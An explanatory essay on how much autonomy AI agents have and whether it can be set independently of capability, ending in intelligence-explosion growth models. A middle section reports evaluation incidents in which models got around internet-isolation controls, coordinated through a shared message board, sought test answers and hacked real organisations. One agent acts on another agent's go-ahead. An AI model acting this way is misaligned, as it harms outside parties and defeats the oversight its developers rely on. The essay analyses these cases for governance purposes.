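The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* in 2012. The report urged the department to make fuller use of autonomous functions in its unmanned vehicles, but to abandon scales based on "levels of autonomy". The board had reviewed many department-funded studies of such levels and found them unhelpful to designers, and even counterproductive.

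The board's main objection was that a vehicle can be at more than one level at the same time. An unmanned aircraft might follow its route by itself while one person points the camera and another decides whether to change the plan. Each function divides the work between people and computers in its own way, several functions run at once, and the divisions change between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing. Sheridan's early work offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time, and the board thought designers had misread it as a series of levels to move up.

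The board blamed this habit for some poor designs. Teams that aimed for the next level focused on the machine and neglected the people working with it, who then had to make up for the design's shortcomings. The word "unmanned" could also mislead. Demand for surveillance flights had outgrown what the systems were built for, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one combat air patrol.

Instead of levels, the board proposed three ways of looking at a design. Designers would ask which functions the computer performs for each kind of user, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and how that division of work changes during a mission. They would also look at what each gain makes worse elsewhere, since software that performs best in expected conditions may adapt badly to a surprise.

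Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have had a related argument about whether levels of automation predict what operators do. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to a critique by their colleague Kaber, agree with much of it. They accept that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ frustratingly from what people observe in real systems. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach he helped create. He argues that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

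Regulators can't study every system in detail, but they still have to decide which ones need more oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that unless agents are graded, rules will apply the same standard to very different agents, burdening harmless ones or leaving dangerous ones unchecked. They suggest that an A.1 agent may need only periodic review, while an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate.

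The board's objection is a reason not to give a whole system one label, but autonomy can still be graded. The board itself describes autonomy as a continuum, from a person making every decision to a person supervising many delegated functions from a distance. Parasuraman and colleagues had already shown how to grade each function separately. The software company could let its model install repairs to internal tools without approval, require approval for repairs to customer billing, and keep the model out of payroll. A regulator would learn more from those three permissions than from an average level of 3.

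The board also assured commanders that people supervise all autonomous systems to some degree, and that the software embodies the limits its designers set. This reasonably describes a drone following programmed waypoints, but it no longer describes every system, because some AI models have got around safeguards. Such models may exercise more autonomy than their designers permit.

Grading by function has its own drawbacks. The rules are longer, and someone has to update them whenever the agent gets a new tool. Adjacent levels may also differ little in risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user to click "approve" first, and conclude that the two pose similar risks if approving is that easy.

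No one can list every important action in advance. A company can list installing code, sending money and deleting files, but an agent may still meet a case nobody thought of, such as a bug fix that changes how a program calculates a customer's debt. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent told to seek approval for "consequential" actions may not reliably recognise them. If the company lets the agent decide which actions are consequential, how much the agent does alone will depend partly on its judgment.

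## Whether autonomy can be set independently of capability

Feng and colleagues claim that autonomy is a design decision. They argue that a system's capability does not fix how much it does without a person, because developers can make a very capable system ask before it acts and can let a much weaker one run by itself. An agent's own judgment complicates this claim if it partly decides how much the agent does alone, because the developer then has less control over the agent's autonomy than a written policy suggests.

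That conclusion is only about what is possible. Capability and autonomy could still tend to rise together, as height and weight do. A system might also fail to stay at the level of autonomy its developer chose. Most objections to the conclusion concern one of these two possibilities.

### Making a capable system ask first

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an early version of the first premise in the 2010s. The pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* before arguing against it. Karnofsky divides a program's work into two steps. First, the program calculates which action would best serve some aim. Then a "tool" shows the result to a person, while an "agent" carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Programmers can change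 the second step without changing the first, so the program can be equally good at finding routes whether or not it also drives the car.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has roughly this kind of switch. By default, the user must approve each action, but they can change a setting to let the same model act without asking.

The two steps are harder to separate in a long job. An agent repairing a program runs the code, sees where it fails, changes something and runs it again, so it acts many times before it has a repair to propose. If the company requires approval only at the end, the engineer controls the installation but none of the earlier actions. If it requires approval every time, the engineer may have to answer hundreds of requests, which takes a lot of time. The first premise holds in both cases, but the developer has to choose which actions need approval.

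### A simple program that nobody stopped

A costly failure at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, illustrated the second premise in 2012. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges without a person approving each order. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong.

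On the morning of 1 August, the router received 212 small customer orders and sent out millions of orders in response. It made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not intend to buy and sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

A few days earlier, a technician had copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had originally counted the shares bought and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. The eighth server therefore kept buying and selling for customers whose orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the orders were complete but did not send this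 information to the router.

Senior staff at Knight saw the unwanted shares pile up soon after the market opened, in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order, and its monitoring tool neither displayed the limits nor raised an alarm. Before trading began, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error in the router, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. While trying to fix the fault, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers fail in the same way. Knight's staff were on the loop, but for 45 minutes they could not work out how to stop the router.

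The router was weak by any general measure of capability, and could not even detect when a job was finished. But it was fast and normally reliable at one narrow task, and Knight would hardly have let it trade alone otherwise. Companies may therefore still consider capability when they decide what software may do, but the case shows that they can give a great deal of autonomy to software with very little capability outside its task. The harm may then depend mostly on the software's speed and its access to money. A compute threshold would not have covered the router, but the rule that the SEC enforced against Knight did, because it applied to any broker with access to the market, however simple its software.

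### How much autonomy people grant

Knight is a single case. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines what large numbers of people let agents do. It draws on Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session, and on a sample of 998,481 separate actions, such as running a program or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

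Anthropic measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted, from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Users also supervised Claude differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

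Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily. If capability alone determined how long Claude worked, turn length should have jumped whenever Anthropic released a better model. Anthropic also compares METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes, but warns that only the second figure measures how long Claude ran.

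The approval figures are the better evidence that people can set autonomy separately from capability. Users of the same product gave Claude different amounts of freedom, and the amount varied with their experience. But some of the difference may have other causes. Users who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the product more from the start. Claude Code also requires approval by default, so some users may take a while to change a setting they never wanted.

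Turn length is harder to interpret because a faster model shortens turns by finishing the same work sooner, while more ambitious tasks lengthen them. Users may also move to a new model gradually, which would smooth out any jump. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, a period in which the number of users doubled. Whether a model can handle more autonomy also depends on the standard used; a 50% success rate on test tasks, for example, would not justify letting a model manage a company's billing unsupervised.

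Some results suggest that autonomy follows capability. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In the sample of customers' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, people may supervise agents least on the jobs that only the most capable models can do.

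In that sample, 73% of the actions appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share with a person in the loop is probably lower. The data come from one company's models, and about half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test an agent's work before using it. A lawyer or a doctor may need longer to check an agent's work, and therefore to trust it.

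Claude's own behaviour also affected the results. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. How much autonomy an agent exercises therefore depends on the company that trains the model, the designers of the product and the person using it. Autonomy is a design decision only if all three count as designers, and a rule that binds only one of them leaves the other two free to change the agent's autonomy.

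### The pressure to take people out

Gwern accepts that people can build systems that only give advice, but expects them to lose out to systems that act. The economic part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a result from computing about how much a process gains when one of its steps gets faster. If a person takes up a share f of the total time, then however fast the machine becomes,

maximum speed-up = 1 / f

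Gwern's example is a trading program in which a human overseer accounts for half of the delay. Speeding up everything except the overseer can never make the program more than twice as fast.

The software company's approval arrangement shows how this pressure grows. Suppose the model takes three minutes to write a repair and an engineer takes ten to check it, one repair at a time. Each repair takes 13 minutes, and dropping the check would make the process about four times as fast. Now suppose a new model writes repairs of the same quality in 18 seconds. If the company keeps the check, each repair still takes more than ten minutes, only about a fifth less than before. Dropping the check would now make the process about 34 times as fast, so the company has a much stronger incentive to remove the engineer.

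People may also stop improving on what an AI system does alone. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the moves to the programs and chose among their suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

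Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can run an experiment, look something up or decide to think for longer can learn things that a system with a fixed set of data cannot. An agent can also choose not to act and do whatever a tool does, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has learned when not to act.

Other researchers have proposed designs that rely less on agents. Eric Drexler's 2019 model of AI services describes many systems that each perform a bounded task, in place of a single agent pursuing broad goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate how likely various answers are, without pursuing goals in the world. It could also estimate the risk of an action proposed by another agent, so that people could block the action if the risk was too high.

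Neither proposal requires agents to disappear. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler writes that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". These designs differ from Gwern's forecast over how much people would lose by keeping a system that only advises. Amdahl's law implies that this loss varies with the job. If a drug trial takes 1,000 hours and a scientist spends one of them approving the choice of compound, removing the scientist saves a tenth of one per cent of the time. AlphaFold is useful without any power to act. In trading or cyber defence, where seconds matter, the loss would be much larger.

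The commercial pressure for autonomy is clear in programming. Anthropic reported in a later study of about 400,000 sessions that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and few people would want to approve every command for that long. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, also argues that AI companies make their systems more agent-like because users want it and it makes business sense.

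All this shows that capability pushes autonomy up, but not that capability alone determines autonomy. People tend to drive powerful cars faster, but speed limits still work, partly because they apply to everyone. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the spread of agents, and a rule that applied to every company would help one that wanted to keep its engineer but feared competition from a rival that had not. *Aren't AIs just tools?* claims that training AI systems to be more effective also tends to make them more driven, so developers cannot get an obedient tool just by wanting one. If that is right, some of the pressure towards autonomy comes from the system itself, which is not true of a car.

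### A test that finds the least help an agent needs

A regulator that wanted to limit autonomy would need a way to measure it. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent attempts a set of tasks with a user available to help. The tester chooses a pass mark. In the first round the user gives no help, and an agent that reaches the mark gets the highest rating, level 5. If it falls short, the user gives approvals and rejections in the next round, as an approver at level 4 would, and becomes more involved in each later round until the agent passes. The rating depends on the least user involvement the agent needs to pass.

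An agent's need for help depends largely on its capability. The software company's model can repair 80 of 100 faulty programs without help. If T is 75%, it passes in the first round and gets level 5, even if the company requires an engineer's consent for every installation. If T is 85%, the same model gets a lower rating. Retraining could also raise the rating without giving the model more freedom. Feng and colleagues argue that testers should measure autonomy separately from capability, but this test mixes the two.

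Even if testers examine each agent as the company has set it up, they can give the same rating to an agent that waits for approval and one that doesn't. If the software makes the agent wait, it will stall in the first round, pass in the second and correctly get level 4. A second agent that never waits, and makes too many bad repairs on its own, would also fail the first round and pass the second, because the user rejected its worst work. It too would be rated level 4, although it would install every repair if nobody stopped it. Knight's faulty router would have failed the first round as well, since it could not do its job unaided, yet it traded for 45 minutes without asking anyone.

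To get one of the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, a developer would have to show that its agent behaves at the certified level and no higher. Failing a task without help is no evidence of that, because an agent can take every step itself and still get the task wrong. A more useful test would give the agent the chance to act without approval and record whether it did. The assisted evaluation instead measures how much supervision an agent needs to do acceptable work, which an employer would want to know before deciding what to permit.

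### Systems that went beyond their permission

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on isolated virtual computers. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. About 700 agents took part in the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. They were supposed to work separately, but they set up a shared message board, divided up the work and looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems.

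Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI's explanation is that its models rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during an earlier training run that contributed to the model. Training had reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to repeat it in July.

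Some of the agents refused to join in after reading the message board. Another recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. A different agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation. Feng and colleagues' definition of a user includes other AI agents, so the paused agent arguably had an approver.

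A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a security incident in early July did not know how much these mattered. OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident on 21 July. METR and the research group Redwood Research later published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the weeks when the behaviour first appeared.

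The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. The models were told to break into a fictional target, with no stated limits on where to look.

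The three models involved in the incidents reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the open internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic takes some encouragement from this but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It also says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have.

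*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar incident in August. According to Meta's statement, quoted by Shepparton News, Irregular had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta said the model had not escaped from its test environment and promised a full account once it had the facts. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, again in tests run by Irregular, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*.

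A company sets an agent's permitted autonomy partly through instructions and partly through access settings. Anthropic and Meta meant to keep their models off the internet, but the settings gave the models access. Better configuration would have prevented those incidents, although a much weaker model could have had the same access without breaking into anything. At OpenAI, the settings were meant to confine the models, but the models found a way out. This case is stronger evidence against the claim that autonomy can be set independently of capability, because the models' capability helped them exceed the autonomy OpenAI had allowed.

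OpenAI's problems spanned more than one week. Tom's Guide reports that by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected their systems or websites. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That count alone does not show how serious the incidents were.

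The four companies' hacking incidents all happened in testing, where models often run without the safeguards that customers' versions have. But unrequested actions also occur in ordinary use. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes "unbidden actions" by an agent that Meta had already launched. These actions led employees to worry that the agent was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data.

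### Setting a limit and making it hold

None of these incidents shows that a model's capability determines how much autonomy it is permitted. OpenAI had not authorised its models to enter Hugging Face's systems, and their success in doing so did not change what they were allowed to do. A company can still require a very capable model to ask before it acts, even if competition makes that expensive, and a law can oblige the company to do so.

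Design also affects how much autonomy a model exercises, up to a point. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer systems while taking the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning, which was not running on those tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

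But a hundredfold reduction can still leave many incidents, because companies run agents so many times. The six runs Anthropic found were about one in 23,500 of those it searched. That figure is weak evidence of how often Claude would do the same elsewhere, but at that rate a million runs would produce more than 40 such cases. If a company cuts the rate by a factor of a hundred and then runs its agents a hundred times as often, it will have as many incidents as before.

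Controls can also stop working when a company replaces its model. If the software company withholds the password for installing repairs, a more capable successor might find another way to install them, even though the company's policy, the password and the engineer's instructions have not changed. The company can keep the same permissions when it upgrades the model, but it has to test again whether the new model can get around them.

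OpenAI likewise says that its monitoring, alignment and security must stay ahead of what its models can do, "including pacing capabilities when needed". It paused one stage of training for the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. To keep control of what its models did on their own, OpenAI had to slow the development of their capabilities.

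## The intelligence explosion: the argument and its mathematics

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a mechanism that can lead to an intelligence explosion, but doesn't have to. In the successor arrangement, the software company's model works on the training code for its replacement. Suppose the replacement is 10% better at this work than the original, the next model is 5% better than the replacement, the one after that is 2.5% better again, and so on. However many times the company repeated the cycle, it would never get a model 22% better than the original. If the first gain were still 10% but each later gain were double the last, the tenth replacement would be more than 50 times as good as the ninth. AI helps build better AI in both cases, but only the growing gains produce an explosion.

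### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

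The argument does not say how much better each machine would be than the last, or how soon it would arrive. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides it into premises, so that an opponent has to say which one fails. ("Singularity" is a popular name for the explosion, though it also has a stricter mathematical meaning.)

| Premise | Claim | Chalmers's main support |
|---|---|---|
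| Equivalence | There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human | Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it on purpose |
| Extension | Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human | People will probably reach human-level AI by a method they can go on improving, such as machine learning |
| Amplification | Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse | Each system can design a better successor than its own designer could |

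Here "soon" means within decades, and each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to proceed.

Whether the extension premise holds depends on the method used to create the AI. Chalmers points out that people already create human-level intelligence by having children, but that getting better at reproduction would not produce geniuses. Copying a human brain onto a computer might have the same limitation, since making the copy more exact would not make it more intelligent. Machine learning is different because researchers can improve the algorithm or train for longer.

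The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's argument depends on a similar assumption. If a designer who is 10% more intelligent can build a system that is only 5% better, the gains shrink as they did in the opening example. In brief support of the thesis, Chalmers suggests that Alan Turing's design ability differed only slightly from an average person's, yet the difference was enough for Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

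### Objections to the amplification premise

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may approach human intelligence but questions the growth that is supposed to follow. Thorstad objects that the Turing example is one observation from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that the same ratio would hold over many generations of machines. Thorstad also objects that intelligence is not the same as design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer.

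Thorstad expects gains to shrink mainly because good ideas get harder to find, since researchers find the easiest ones first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a trend called Moore's law, but only because the industry put in far more people and money as the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find no matter who looked for them.

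Bottlenecks are another reason. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the time a process takes can't be shortened, the whole process can get at most ten times faster. Faster thinking would do little to speed up mining materials, building chip factories or generating power.

Thorstad concludes that an explosion is physically possible but that its defenders have not produced enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim. Chalmers had already called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind, but replied that the proportionality thesis need not hold forever. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence and each generation is 10% better than the last, 49 generations are enough. Returns could collapse after that without preventing superintelligence. The objection therefore succeeds only if returns diminish fast enough to matter within those generations, which is a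 quantitative question.

### The growth equation

Many models of RSI use one equation:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is some measure of AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how strongly the rate of improvement depends on current ability. When A doubles, the rate of improvement rises about 1.4 times if r is 0.5, doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

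Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. The three cases begin close together.

| Time | r = 0.5, A = (1 + t/2)² | r = 1, A = e^t | r = 2, A = 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 years | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 years | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | No finite value |

When r is 1, growth is exponential, so A always takes the same time to double. When r is 2, A grows without limit as time approaches one year, which mathematicians call a singularity. In this equation, any r above 1 produces a singularity in finite time.

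Most of the rise comes at the end. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Almost everyone who uses such models expects the equation to fit for a while and then fail, as it did for population, before ability becomes infinite. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve of this kind to the number of people in the world and found that it reached infinity in 2026. Although the curve matched past growth well, population growth then slowed, and the United Nations later projected that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

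### Where r comes from

Economists have a standard way to put diminishing returns into an equation. The version that researchers have adapted for RSI goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating work or getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by about 30% for the same number of researchers. With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows down, as in Thorstad's fishing example.

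AI can change the number of researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research as well as people do, and that A is its efficiency, meaning how many AI researchers a given amount of computing power can run. With computing power C, the number of researchers is then

L = C·A

so that

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive when λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and the model leads to a singularity. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.7 and growth is slower than exponential.

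An explosion can therefore happen despite diminishing returns, as long as the growing number of AI researchers outweighs them. Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders of the explosion already include diminishing returns in their models. The disagreement is about whether λ or β is larger.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, try to answer that from past data. When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the equation settles into a state where λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. So λ must be greater than β if the efficiency of AI software has grown faster than the research workforce. Eth and Davidson conclude that efficiency probably has grown faster. As part of their evidence, they note that the best image-recognition programs in 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing power that equally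 good ones needed in 2012. They argue that if AI took over all AI research, it could create far more advanced systems within months, even with no new hardware.

Researchers also had more computing power for their experiments each year, so this estimate may attribute to them progress that the extra computing power made possible. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would have to proceed without those increases.

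*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) frames the problem as whether thinking can replace experiments. It uses the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally and the elasticity is one half. With one unit of each, research effort is 1. With the same computing power, ten units of labour raise effort to about 1.8, and a billion raise it to just under 2. If the elasticity were 1 or more, effort would keep rising without limit as labour increased.

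Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments need less computing power, so the same computers can run more of them. That helps if small experiments reliably predict how large models will behave, but much less if researchers have to test each idea at full size.

The standard models also assume that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, since extra researchers help only if people can divide the work into useful pieces and recombine the results. Automation might multiply the workforce far beyond anything in the historical data, and if λ fell as a result, r would fall with it. Epoch AI still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

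Other models add feedback from the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the effects of discoveries in one field on research in another, and of extra output that pays for more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Korinek, who co-wrote that paper, is more cautious about automating research alone in a review with Trammell of the economics of such AI. They conclude that it would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one. The two papers differ partly because they consider explosive growth in different things, and economic growth also requires building things.

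### Generation time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to finish a new model before that model can help develop the next one. The generation time is how long one round of this cycle takes. Toby Ord of Oxford University examines the consequences of this step-by-step improvement in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research organisation Forethought published on 28 August 2026.

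Ord uses an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI running on those computers then takes over their work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

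By the end of the fourth year, infinitely many doublings would have occurred. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. He distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion because a researcher can become faster without becoming more intelligent, and either explosion could happen without the other.

The rounds have to get shorter quickly enough. If they took one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, they would also shrink towards zero, but their total would grow past any limit. No date would ever come by which infinitely many rounds had finished. Ord proves that a process made up of rounds has a singularity only if two conditions both hold:

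- the generation times add up to a finite total
- the gains in A add up to an infinite total

A singularity requires both conditions, however strongly one of them is met. Suppose round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, an enormous and growing factor. There is no singularity, because the times add up without limit. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A, there is a singularity, because the total time is finite and the small gains still add up without limit.

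If generation time cannot fall below some minimum, a singularity is impossible, because computer speed stays finite on every date, however rapidly it grows. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no round can take less than three months. The doublings finish after 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 years, so after four years computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, rather than infinitely fast. They then double four times a year, making them 512 times as fast as at the start after five years and 8,192 times as fast after six.

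Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely. An AI system might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but improving pre-training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably soon run out of improvements. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* similarly distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and the production loop has the longest because it involves building factories. Even if better software alone could not sustain an explosion, combining it with better chip designs might.

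Growth can also be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. In a continuous model, this requires an unusual equation, such as dA/dt = A·log(A). Starting from 2, A would be about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it would never become infinite. Ord finds that once the model includes separate rounds, increasing returns normally produce this kind of growth.

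Ord sketches how a real explosion might go. Ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds of improvement get shorter and growth speeds up. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally it levels off. The chips, the training data or the type of algorithm might set this ceiling, which could be well below the highest intelligence that is physically possible.

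### What the models measure

The equations work whatever A stands for, but in many recent models it is efficiency. Ord notes that these models describe an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence. If A rises a thousandfold, a company can run a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same computers, but each is no more intelligent than before. This may understate what would happen, since some of those researchers could work on making AI more intelligent, but the models do not show that they would succeed.

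*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two kinds of gain separately. A 1% rise in the level of technology increases by η% the research that each unit of computing power can do, and reduces by μ% the share of research tasks that only people can do. If people alone can do 10% of the tasks and μ is 2, a 1% rise brings their share down to 9.8%. The model treats tasks as complements, so doing more of one does little to make up for doing too little of another. A million extra copies of an AI researcher are of limited use if every project still has to wait for a person. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models AI's effect on research in different fields, and his result also depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how well it performs them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

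Even when A does measure ability, the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. A chess program that gains 100 Elo rating points every year improves linearly on the Elo scale. But each 100 points multiply its odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.8, so its improvement is exponential if A is the odds, and neither scale is the true one.

This partly answers another of Thorstad's objections, that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Thorstad's examples include chess and Go ratings, which would grow exponentially if expressed as odds of winning. The objection still stands for the other examples, such as weather prediction and protein folding, which do not use Elo ratings. Thorstad also asks what it would mean for intelligence to keep pace with hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between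 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

Taking the logarithm of a measure, as Elo does, can make faster-than-exponential growth look ordinary, but it cannot remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit. Other changes of measure can remove one. If a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, the average time between mistakes goes to infinity, but the share of correct answers only rises to 100%. METR's time horizon could go to infinity in a similar way. An infinite horizon would mean that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. It might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and a better system could still do harder tasks with less computing power.

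### What growth data can and cannot show

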